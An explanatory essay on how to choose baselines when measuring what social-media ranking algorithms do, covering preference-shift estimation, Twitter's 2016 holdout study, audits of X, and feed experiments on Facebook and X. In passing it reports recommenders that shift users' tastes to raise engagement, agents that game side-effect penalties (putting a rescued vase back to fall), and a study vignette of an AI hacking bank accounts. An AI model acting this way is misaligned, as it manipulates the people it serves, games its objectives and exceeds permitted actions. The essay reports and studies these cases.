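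A chronological feed is therefore a reasonable baseline for measuring what today's ranking adds, given the accounts people already follow and the posts others already write. It can't show what a platform has done to its users over ten years. For overtly harmful content, Lum and Lazovich suggest counting how many people see it, without using a baseline. That count is enough for a platform that wants to reduce such exposure, but it doesn't show how much of the exposure the ranking caused.

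### What a user would have come to want

Past recommendations can change a person's tastes as well as her follow list. If they do, the baseline has to include the tastes she would otherwise have had. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate those tastes.

They represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers uₜ, and the item she chooses as a list xₜ of the same length. The value she gets from the item, which they treat as engagement, is uₜ·xₜ, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If her preferences for politics and music are (0.8, 0.2), a purely political video (1, 0) is worth 0.8 to her and a purely musical one (0, 1) 0.2.

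Nobody can observe these preferences, so the method assumes a choice model, a formula for how likely a user with given preferences is to pick each item on her screen. Here, the probability rises exponentially with the item's value to her. The researchers then train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's next preferences, the choice model turns the estimate into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match what users chose. To forecast preferences under a new recommender, the researchers have it propose items, then they simulate the user's choice, add it to her history and repeat.

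This forecast starts from the user's current preferences, which the existing recommender may already have changed. To estimate what her preferences would have been if she had used another recommender from the beginning, the researchers first use a separate network to infer her initial preferences from her later choices. They then simulate her whole history under the other recommender, starting from those inferred preferences.

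Carroll and colleagues also define "safe shifts", the preference changes they are willing to trust, and flag large departures from them for further investigation. The crudest safe shift is no change at all. The more interesting one is the natural preference shift, which would ideally be how a user's preferences would develop if she could see and take in all the available content. Since no such user exists, they approximate having no recommender by using one that picks items at random.

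The distance between actual and safe preferences is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

The distance measures how much more the user values the items she chose than she would have with safe preferences. Suppose her natural preferences would have been (0.2, 0.8) for political and musical videos. The political video is worth 0.8 to her now instead of 0.2, so it adds 0.6 to the distance. To discourage such shifts, the researchers train the recommender to maximize the sum of an item's value under her current, initial and natural preferences. If her initial preferences were (0.4, 0.6), the political video scores 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.4 and the musical one scores 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.6, so the recommender chooses the musical one. A recommender that maximized only current engagement would have chosen the political video.

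They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The users started with similar tastes, and the simulation made people with certain other tastes more predictable and so easier to engage. The table gives total scores over ten steps:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
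| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement moved users far from their initial tastes, toward items they would on balance have disliked under their natural preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that reduction as slight, but it is large enough to matter to a company.

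Those scores use the true preferences, which no real platform has. When the researchers used preferences estimated by the learned model, the penalized recommender still scored better overall. But the estimated value of the unpenalized long-term recommender's items under natural preferences was +2.05, when the true value was −1.09. An auditor with only the estimates would have known which recommender was better but would have thought the worse one fairly harmless.

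The result always depends on the assumed model of the user. Different preferences can lead to the same choices, and the choice model largely determines which preferences are inferred. A wrong choice model can sometimes be detected because it predicts choices badly, but not always. The researchers designed the simulation so that a recommender could gain by shifting preferences, so it shows that the method can detect such shifts, but not how common they are on real platforms. The random recommender is not neutral either. Simulated users who received random recommendations drifted in the opposite direction from those who used the other recommenders. On a real platform, a random feed would reflect whatever people upload most, so it is odd to call the resulting tastes natural.

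### Starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction

Carroll and colleagues compare their safe shifts to the baselines used in research on side effects, the unwanted changes that an AI agent makes to its surroundings while it performs a task. Designers cannot list every such change in advance, so Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general penalty from the agent's reward:

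r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s is from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their preferred d is relative reachability, which measures how much harder the agent's actions have made other states to reach, on average, compared with the baseline. They compare three baselines, and each can give the agent a bad incentive.

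- **Starting state.** The baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who will eat it. Eating is irreversible, so the agent avoids a penalty by taking the dish off the belt. In the experiments, agents penalized for lost reachability did this, although they could have reached their goal just as quickly without touching the dish.
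- **Inaction.** The baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never done anything. An agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.
- **Stepwise inaction.** The baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its last action. This removes the reason to put the vase back. But when an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means a crash, so spilling coffee in the car costs it nothing: the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

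*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) extends the last problem to any task that needs continuous control. Inaction is a safe default for a cleaning robot but not for these tasks, and the paper describes designing safe baselines for them as an open problem. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) adds a difficulty with delayed effects. If an agent opens the front door to go shopping, the open door becomes part of the stepwise baseline, so the agent has no reason to close it.

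Feeds raise the same problems. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) uses a starting-state baseline. It gives automated accounts fixed interests and compares the share of matching videos they receive with the share before personalization takes hold. If an election began halfway through such a test, political videos might become more common for everyone, and the comparison would wrongly attribute that increase to personalization. An inaction baseline instead compares a user with how she would be if she had never had the recommender. The penalty in Carroll and colleagues' method can then repeat the mistake with the vase. If recommendations had moved a user from gambling streams to cooking videos, but random recommendations would have left her watching gambling, the penalty would favour gambling streams. Comparing the recommender with switching it off today resembles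 stepwise inaction, and leaves out anything it has already changed, such as the follow list.

In a comment under her post, Krakovna says a baseline is meant to show what happens by default, not what should happen. Someone who wants to assign blame needs a separate standard for what should happen.

### Matching the baseline to the purpose

A workable rule is to compare the system with an alternative that was, or still is, open to the person whose conduct or decision is in question. Stray and colleagues recommend comparing several algorithms, and they ask anyone who measures amplification to state both the baseline and the time horizon. This is good advice whenever more than one party will use the result.

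When assigning blame, the alternative has to be something the company could have done with what it knew at the time, such as keeping the previous version or using a safer objective it had already tested. People tend to use a different baseline, in which the AI is absent. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after a user told it to make money. They rated the outcome as less likely without the AI (16.1 on average) than without the user (38.3), and judged the AI more severely than the user. These ratings are relevant to whether the AI made a difference, but judging its developer fairly also requires knowing what safeguards the developer could have built.

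For redesign, the useful baselines are the current version and other versions engineers could release, tested long enough for users and publishers to adapt. Comparing a feed with no feed at all gives engineers little information about what to change.

For **regulation**, the alternative is what the rule would require, adopted by as many people as would use it. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling, and a chronological feed can meet that requirement. Pisani and colleagues simulated a switch to a chronological feed on Italian Twitter. When everyone switched, segregation fell in every run, and users made 1.5 fewer retweets a month on average. When only 10% switched, segregation still fell in 86% of runs. However, they chose those 10% at random, and people who opt out of profiling are unlikely to be typical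 users. Regulators would also do well to write the baseline into the rule. EU DisinfoLab's *Mapping algorithmic amplification* (2025) describes four German cases, against X, TikTok, Amazon and Meta, that test how platforms' design shapes what people see, and finds that the term "algorithmic amplification" is still poorly defined.

For a **user's own decision**, the baseline is what she would do instead. If she is thinking of changing a setting, the baseline is the chronological feed with her own follow list, including any accounts she followed because of past recommendations. If she is thinking of deleting the app, it is how she would otherwise spend the evening. An average effect from an experiment is only a starting point for her, because people want different things from a feed. One of the Mastodon users missed having an algorithm push the most relevant posts to the top, but also found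 that he didn't really miss anything with chronological order.

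## Measuring amplification against users who never had the algorithm

A randomized holdout is a random group of users whom a company keeps off a system for comparison with other users. Twitter created one in 2016, when it began ranking the home timeline with machine learning. It kept a random 1% of accounts worldwide on the chronological feed and assigned 1% of new accounts to the same group. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used this control group in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* to find out which politicians and news sources gained most from ranking.

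The study compared the control group with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked timeline, as most of Twitter did. The Conversation reports 11,617,373 control users and 46,470,596 treated users. Many of these accounts were dormant or automated, but nearly 2 million control accounts were active daily.

Control users saw a chronological feed that included retweets by accounts they followed. Treated users saw a ranked selection that also included some posts from accounts they didn't follow, such as posts that someone they followed had liked. Treated users could temporarily switch to newest first on a phone, and the researchers still counted them as treated, so the study measures the effect of having ranking as the default. That effect is probably smaller than the effect of using ranking all the time.

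Twitter still personalized the control users' search results, trends, notifications and "Who to follow" suggestions, and Huszár and colleagues warn against saying that this group received no algorithmic recommendations. The baseline is Twitter with a chronological home timeline. This baseline partly avoids the problem, described in the previous section, that a chronological feed can inherit a follow list built by earlier ranking. A ranked timeline had never influenced whom these users followed, so the comparison includes some of the ways ranking had changed other users' follow lists since 2016.

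### Reach and the amplification ratio

The reach of a set of posts is the number of people in a group who encountered at least one of them in a given period, here a day. An encounter means that at least half of the post stayed on the screen for half a second. If R₁ is the reach among treated users and R₀ the reach among control users, the amplification ratio is

a = ((R₁ + 1) / (4R₀ + 4) − 1) × 100%

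The 4 corrects for the treated group being four times as large, and the added constants prevent division by zero. Suppose that on one day 1,000 control users and 10,680 treated users see a post from a party. Then a = (10,681 / 4,004 − 1) × 100% ≈ 167%, so a treated user was 2.67 times as likely as a control user to see the party's posts. If 4,000 treated users had seen one instead, a would be almost zero.

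The constants matter when audiences are tiny. If a legislator's posts reach 3 control users and 12 treated users, they reach the same share of each group, but the formula gives 13/16 − 1, or −19%.

In the amplification ratio, a person who sees thirty posts counts the same as a person who sees one, but the ratio still rises if treated users open Twitter more often. In *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, Bandy and Lazovich (2023) found that users with ranked timelines saw insults and similar posts that break no rule at a slightly lower rate. These users still saw more of them in total, because they looked at more posts. Some of the amplification of political posts may likewise come from heavier use. This is less of a problem for comparisons between parties, because each party's figures come from the same two groups of users.

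### Parties and individual politicians

Huszár and colleagues identified 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries and measured their reach within their own countries from 1 April to 15 August 2020. Ranking amplified every major party, some by more than 200%. In six of the countries, it amplified the largest mainstream party of the right significantly more than its counterpart on the left. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Liberals by 43% and the Conservatives by 167%, and in the United Kingdom, where it amplified Labour by 112% and the Conservatives by 176%.

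Leaving out the leading government and opposition figures in Canada and the United Kingdom changed the results little. Ranking did not consistently favour governing parties, since the Conservatives it favoured were in government in the United Kingdom but in opposition in Canada. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country.

For American news, the results depended partly on who classified the outlets. Under AllSides' ratings, ranking amplified partisan sources more than centrist ones, and the right slightly more than the left. Under Ad Fontes Media's ratings, the partisan left had notably low amplification, at 10.5%. The two companies disagree most about left-leaning publications.

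When the researchers compared individual politicians, they found no statistically significant link between party and amplification. Some politicians gained as much as 400%, while others reached fewer people with ranked timelines than with chronological ones. This is compatible with the party results because a party's reach is not the sum of its members' reach, since someone who sees posts from two Conservatives counts only once for the party.

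In a hypothetical example, two parties have two politicians each, and two groups of users are the same size. Every politician reaches 100 people in the group with a chronological feed and 200 in the group with a ranked feed, so each has an amplification of 100%.

| | Chronological audiences | Party reach | Ranked audiences | Party reach | Party amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | the same 100 people | 100 | two separate sets of 200 | 400 | 300% |
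| Party B | two separate sets of 100 | 200 | the same 200 people | 200 | 0% |

Ranking has treated all four politicians the same, yet it has quadrupled one party's reach and left the other's unchanged. The difference between real parties would be smaller. A party's figure also depends mostly on its prominent accounts, whereas the individual comparison gives a backbencher the same weight as a party leader.

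The party figures support the claim that ranking, compared with chronological order, spread Conservative messages to more Canadians than Liberal ones. A politician who says that ranking held her back because of her party needs evidence from the individual figures, which don't support her claim, though a small disadvantage could be hard to detect when politicians in the same party vary so much.

Neither result explains the pattern. Twitter acknowledged this when it published the study, and said that amplification is a problem if the preferential treatment comes from how the algorithm is built rather than how people interact with it. A holdout can't separate these causes, because control users lack the whole ranked timeline, including whatever it has learned from users.

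### How ranking reaches the control group

Suppose the ranked timeline shows a woman a legislator's post that she would have missed in chronological order, and she retweets it. A control user who follows her then sees the post in his chronological feed and counts toward the legislator's reach in the control group. If Twitter had no ranking, neither would have seen it. This is called interference, which means that one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. It can happen on a large scale because most of the people whom control users follow have ranked timelines.

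Suppose the treated and control groups are the same size, and the legislator would reach 100 people in each if Twitter had no ranking. She now reaches 200 treated users, so ranking has doubled her reach among them. If retweets by people with ranking bring her 25 extra control users, the measured amplification is 200/125 − 1, or 60%, instead of 100%. Huszár and colleagues accept that the comparison can't give an unbiased estimate of the average causal effect. They decided against statistical corrections, which couldn't guarantee one either.

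Interference can also happen through what people write. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) hid toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and the posts those users wrote were less toxic. If a ranked timeline shows people more hostility, they may write more hostile posts, which their followers in the control group may then read.

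Huszár and colleagues think their figures probably understate the true effect, because they expect interference to shrink the difference between the groups. This is plausible for a popular party, and the treated users who switched ranking off also lower the figures. But people read a limited number of posts, so if retweets of famous politicians fill a control user's feed, he may stop scrolling before he reaches a post by an obscure politician. Suppose the obscure politician would reach 100 people without any ranking, and now reaches 120 treated users but only 80 control users. The measured amplification is 50%, but the true effect is 20%.

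Even if every party's figure is too low, the gap between two parties may be too wide. Suppose ranking triples the reach of both, from 100 to 300, but retweets raise only the first party's reach in the control group, to 150. The first party then shows an amplification of 100% and the second 200%. Interference could explain the whole Canadian gap only if it inflated the Liberals' control reach by 87% relative to the Conservatives' (2.67/1.43 ≈ 1.87), whereas 30% would be enough to explain the British gap (2.76/2.12 ≈ 1.30). The Canadian result is therefore harder to dismiss than the British one, although the study did not measure this inflation in either country.

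### A Twitter without ranking

A 1% holdout can't show what Twitter would be like if nobody had ranking, because politicians write for the other 99%. Suppose 20% of their posts would be angry without ranking, but they raise that to 50% because ranking rewards anger. Angry posts then make up 50% of what control users see and 70% of what treated users see. The holdout shows a difference of 20 percentage points, but introducing ranking has raised the share by 30 points for control users and 50 points for treated users.

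The incentive in this example is realistic. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, found that accounts that posted more conflict-stirring content gained visibility in Twitter's ranked feed in February 2023, and they warn that this may encourage people to stir up controversy. How far writers have adapted is a separate question, and to measure it, a company would have to switch whole countries, or communities with few outside ties, to a chronological feed and wait for people to change how they post.

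The small holdout therefore gives a good estimate of what happens when a few people switch to a chronological feed, but it doesn't reliably predict the effects of a ban on ranking.

### A treatment that kept changing

Twitter maintained the holdout to improve its product. Its engineers did not train the ranking models on control users' data, but they routinely tested the models' predictions on that data and used the results when deciding which features to release. They also used differences between the two groups to improve the ranking. The treatment therefore changed between 2016 and 2020, partly because of the experiment.

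The party figures thus describe the ranking that Twitter used in mid-2020. They are not an average since 2016 or an estimate for X today. Reusing one control group can also bias the comparison. If engineers keep the changes that look best against it, some will have looked good by luck, and the comparison will overstate the ranking's performance on the measures the engineers were watching. Engineers were more likely to be watching engagement than the reach of Canadian parties, so this bias is more serious for a claim that ranking makes people use Twitter more.

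### Baselines without a holdout

Outside researchers have no access to a group like Twitter's, made up of users who never had the algorithm, and even researchers inside the company have used other baselines. In *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline*, Belli, Yee and colleagues (2022) divided each user's audience by a product of followers and posts, and called a user amplified if the result was above the American median. By that definition half of all users are amplified under any ranking, so the measure can compare groups of users but can't show what ranking added.

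Many outsiders run automated accounts and record what the platform shows them. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) analysed 18 such accounts during the American midterm elections of November 2022. Each began by following one Senate candidate and followed more accounts twice a day. The baseline was the same account's chronological feed, recorded in the same session as the ranked one. Politicians wrote 2.9% of the chronological posts and 5.4% of the ranked ones. Ranking also shifted the average author to the right by 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. An account's follow list mattered far more, with a gap of 1.54 between accounts with right-leaning and left-leaning lists.

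This baseline removes differences in how often people use Twitter, but half of the accounts grew their follow lists from Twitter's own suggestions, a problem the holdout partly avoids. The result can also depend on the denominator. Accounts with left-leaning lists saw 89 links to low-quality sites in 12,491 chronological posts and only 14 in 13,120 ranked posts. But the ranked feed showed few links of any kind, and about 9% of those led to low-quality sites, compared with about 4% in the chronological feed. The first comparison is relevant to how much bad information a user sees, and the second to whether ranking favours bad sources among the links it shows.

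A chronological feed contains only posts from accounts the user follows, so it provides no baseline for posts from strangers. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, therefore compared automated accounts with one another. They ran 120 accounts on X around the 2024 presidential election, divided equally into four groups. One group followed left-leaning sources, one followed right-leaning sources, one followed a balanced mix and one followed nobody. They adapted the formula of Huszár and colleagues, using the balanced accounts in place of the control group. The left- and right-leaning accounts saw more posts from strangers who shared their leaning and fewer from strangers who didn't.

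The balanced accounts also had ranked feeds, so anything X does equally to everyone cancels out of this ratio. If X showed Elon Musk's posts twice as often to every group, for example, the ratio would not change. Among the 20 users that X showed most to accounts that followed nobody, right-leaning users received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning users 13%. Calling that a bias requires assuming a fair split, which could be equal shares, each side's share of all posts, or its share of what people like.

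*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (Prama, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) compared each party's share of the posts written with its share of the posts in the feed. The researchers ran two automated accounts that followed seven to nine politicians from each of eight parties. Politicians from the far-right AfD wrote 15.2% of the posts by German politicians in the study but 37.9% of those in the feed. In the 2020 holdout study, the far right had generally gained less than moderate parties. X's ranking may have changed since then, but the two studies also used different baselines, and AfD posts drew more likes and retweets than other parties' posts. The two results can't show which of these explains the difference.

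Efstratiou and colleagues used data that Milli and colleagues had collected and released, containing the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 real users. They selected 188 left-leaning and 188 right-leaning users with similar backgrounds. Musk appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 users and in the ranked feeds of 179. Right-leaning accounts in general gained visibility under ranking, but the gain disappeared once the researchers controlled for posting style, verification and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted the account. Left-leaning accounts still lost some visibility after these controls.

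With those controls, the baseline becomes a neutral account that posts in the same style and gets the same attention from Musk. Comparing a right-leaning account's gains with that baseline helps to test whether the software favours a political side as such. But if some accounts post aggressively because ranking rewards it, the controls also remove part of ranking's effect. Efstratiou and colleagues say that their findings are not necessarily causal.

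Outsiders can sometimes run their own randomized experiments. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports one that studied attitudes. Northwestern University (2026) describes another, on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. Researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The chronological feed and one designed to diversify content showed people less contentious posts than the engagement-based feed did. Because the researchers built the feeds, they knew exactly what they were comparing, which auditors of X do not. But the participants were already active on Bluesky, and eight weeks is much shorter than the four years that some of Twitter's control users had spent without a ranked timeline.

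## Whether to switch the system on or off, and what persists

Researchers without a holdout like Twitter's usually study people who have had a ranked feed for years. They remove the ranking for some of these people and observe what changes. This measures the effect of stopping, from which we can infer the effect of the system only if people go back to how they would have been had they never used it.

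### Taking the ranking away

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of this kind, which ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. From 24 September to 23 December, a random group of consenting users saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the default ranking. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook.

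The team's press release, which Scimex published under the title *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, reports that participants with the default ranking spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, and participants with the chronological feed 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about 21% less time than the default group (1.37/1.73 ≈ 0.79).

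In *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, Eckles (2023), who worked for Facebook until 2017, admits that he had guessed 8%, partly based on earlier experiments. He suspects that the drop grew over the three months because people who log in less also post less, so they get fewer likes and comments and have less reason to log in. If he is right, a week-long test would have missed much of the drop.

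The chronological feed also changed what people saw on Facebook:

| Type of content | Share of feed, default ranking | Relative change | Share of feed, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 15.6% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 4.4% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.8% |

These figures are shares of the feed, not numbers of posts. If the number of posts people saw fell in proportion to the time they spent, someone who used to see 1,000 posts would now see 790. She would see about 123 political posts instead of 135, even though they make up a larger share of her feed, and about 35 posts from untrustworthy sources instead of 26.

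Despite these changes, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on issue polarization, political knowledge or affective polarization, which is how much people dislike the opposing party. The experiment was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations. Affective polarization in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or 0.026 a year. Participants answered the surveys about six weeks into the experiment on average, so a change much larger than one year's typical growth would probably have shown up by then. A smaller change could have gone undetected, and could matter if it accumulated for a decade. But the experiment provides no evidence that it would, and American polarization was rising long before Facebook existed.

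Eckles points out one exception: in the unweighted sample, the chronological feed reduced news knowledge by 0.035 standard deviations (95% interval 0.008 to 0.061). The main results weight participants to represent American users, which makes the estimates less precise. He had predicted effects of 0.02 or less on every survey outcome and expected them to be hard to detect in the experiment.

### A comparison group that changed during the study

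The default ranking changed during the experiment. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's news feed to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Readers might therefore conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed does, even though the experiment partly tested an emergency version.

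They used a separate dataset from Meta to count views of articles from more than a thousand news outlets. After the election, untrustworthy outlets' share of the views fell by about 24%. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with the default ranking than with the chronological feed, which is the same difference that the table gives as a 68.8% increase. As a rough calculation, if the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and were in force throughout, the ordinary ranking would have shown about 3.4% untrustworthy content (2.6/0.76) instead of 2.6%. The chronological feed's share, at 4.4%, would still have been higher, but by 28% instead of 69%.

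This correction could be too large or too small. The drop began on 3 November, almost six weeks into the experiment, so applying it to the whole period corrects too much. But Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the drop. The two studies also define untrustworthy content differently.

The dates of the emergency changes would help, but most are not public. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024), by an analyst for the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol, describes a leaked committee memo that covers 12 of the 63 changes. One measure reduced the distribution of posts with keywords about voter fraud. Meta withdrew it on 30 November and restored it after 6 January. Another reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the software's confidence that the post was hate speech or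 incitement. Meta withdrew that measure in early December. The default ranking therefore changed at least twice during the experiment, so the reported effect is an average over several comparisons.

Jackson reports that the researchers behind the study stand by their process and results, and that they warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the original paper said a different ranking system might have given different results. The editors of *Science*, which published the study, still thought the problem serious enough for an editorial, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted on Slashdot as *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

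The objection is strong against the finding on untrustworthy content, although it probably shrinks that finding without reversing it. It is weaker against the finding on attitudes, because the emergency changes may have made the two feeds more alike in some ways and less alike in others, and nobody has shown that the ordinary ranking would have had a detectable effect. The chronological feed is not fully defined either. Before he saw the results, Eckles was unsure how much of the ranking system the researchers would turn off, for instance whether an early stage would still filter out spam.

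### Why switching off can find nothing

Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said the studies added to the case that there was little evidence of social media causing harmful affective polarization. The academics who led the project, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, were more careful, saying in the press release that they don't know why attitudes stayed the same. Possible reasons are that three months was too short, that people have other sources of information, or that the platforms had already been around for too long. The last possibility is an example of history dependence, an effect of past exposure that remains after the system is switched off.

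Suppose a group of people scores 40 on an opinion measured from 0 to 100. They get a ranked feed, and their score rises to 45. Researchers then switch a random half of them to a chronological feed. If the opinion persists, both halves stay at 45 and the researchers find an effect of 0. Other researchers study people who have never had the ranked feed and are still at 40. They switch it on for a random half, whose score rises to 45, and find an effect of 5.

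Let Y(first, second) be the score at the end of the second period, with 1 for a period with the ranked feed and 0 for a period without it:

| History | Score |
|---|---|
| Y(0, 0), never had the ranked feed | 40 |
| Y(0, 1), switched on in the second period | 45 |
| Y(1, 1), had it throughout | 45 |
| Y(1, 0), switched off in the second period | 45 |

The switch-off test estimates Y(1, 0) − Y(1, 1) = 0, and the switch-on test estimates Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 5. Both experiments are sound, but a person who asks what the feed has done to her opinions wants a third quantity, Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), which here is also 5. The switch-off test can't estimate it because nobody in that test has the history (0, 0).

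The feed's effect on opinions may also fade after the feed is switched off. If a share p of the effect E persists until the final survey, switching the feed off changes the score by −(1 − p)E. With E = 5, the change is 0 if the whole effect persists, −2.5 if half does and −5 if none does. A change of zero can therefore mean that the feed never had an effect (E = 0) or that its effect has persisted completely (p = 1). A larger sample would not distinguish between the two, because it would only give a more precise estimate of (1 − p)E.

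### Switching X's algorithm on

To separate them, researchers need people who are not already using the algorithm. X had such people in 2023, because it let users choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". Gauthier and colleagues recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed they had been using. About 76% had the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the last. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

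This amounts to two experiments. In the first, 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed either stayed there or switched to the algorithm. In the second, 3,759 people who had started on the algorithm either stayed there or switched it off. The table gives average results as percentages:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithm | Switched algorithm off |
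|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities that are Republican issues | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Has no positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

Random assignment supports comparing the first two columns with each other and the last two with each other. Switching the algorithm on increased the share of Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 8.7). Switching it off changed the share by 0.9 points in the conservative direction, a difference that was not statistically significant.

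Gauthier and colleagues also combined related questions into indices. Switching the algorithm on raised the index of conservative policy priorities by 0.11 standard deviations and the overall index of attitudes to policies and current events by 0.12 (interval 0.04 to 0.21). Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026) that such effects are small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks. The effects seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test differences between groups reliably.

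Switching the algorithm off changed the overall index by 0.017. The P value of 0.453 implies a 95% interval from about −0.03 to +0.06, which rules out a full reversal of 0.12 for these users. This is stronger evidence than a non-significant result alone, and it is possible because more people started on the algorithm.

The formula −(1 − p)E gives a rough idea of how much of the effect persisted. If E is 0.12, a fall of no more than 0.03 means that at least three-quarters of the effect remained after seven weeks. If E is 0.04, the bottom of its interval, as little as a quarter may have remained. Both calculations assume that the algorithm had originally moved its long-term users as much as it moved the newcomers.

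Partisanship and affective polarization did not shift when people switched the algorithm on or off. The combined index changed by −0.004 standard deviations when they switched it on and by 0.002 when they switched it off. History dependence could explain why switching off Facebook's ranking left some attitudes unchanged, but the X experiment gives no reason to think it explains the Facebook result on affective polarization, since switching the algorithm on didn't change that either. Seven weeks may be too short for party loyalties to shift. Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment on X in which moving posts expressing partisan animosity up or down the feed changed affective polarization, so the measure can respond when the treatment targets hostile posts.

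Surveys of individuals may also miss changes in who interacts with whom. Pisani and colleagues make this point about the X result, because the fall in segregation in their simulations is visible only across the whole network. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomized trials rely on assumptions that social media can easily violate, especially when the outcome concerns a whole society. These are reasons not to treat a null result for individuals as a null result for a country, but they are not evidence of harm.

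### Following accounts that the algorithm introduced

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persists because users follow some of the strangers whose posts the ranked feed shows them, and they keep seeing those people's posts after switching the ranked feed off.

To check the first step, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, and a language model labelled the posts. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feeds and 14.6% of the chronological ones. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the ranked posts and 21.5% of the chronological ones. News organizations wrote 11.3% of the ranked posts and 26.7% of the chronological ones.

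For the second step, 2,387 participants let the researchers see which accounts they followed after the experiment. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 8.0% of those who stayed there followed conservative accounts, compared with 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on. Switching it on increased follows of conservative activists by 0.18 standard deviations and had no significant effect on follows of liberal accounts or news outlets. Among people who began on the algorithm, switching it off barely changed the share who followed conservative accounts (9.8% and 10.0%), so those who switched it off had evidently unfollowed few of these accounts.

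The third step is the most relevant to baselines. The extension saved both feeds whichever one the participant was using, so the researchers could see what the chronological feed would have shown someone who had switched the algorithm on. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in these feeds than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched, an increase of 60%. The interval is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points, because only 599 people ran the extension at the end and most of them had begun on the algorithm. Before the experiment, the chronological feeds of people assigned to the two conditions did not differ in this way, so chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result.

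The experiment can't establish that the new follows caused the change in opinions. The researchers randomized the feed, not the follow list, and people who were becoming more conservative for other reasons connected with the feed may have followed conservative accounts as a result. An opinion can also persist by itself after someone reads an argument and accepts it. The researchers didn't observe any participant switching the algorithm on and then off again. The claim that the effect lasts is based on two findings together, that newcomers reacted to the algorithm and that long-term users didn't react to its removal.

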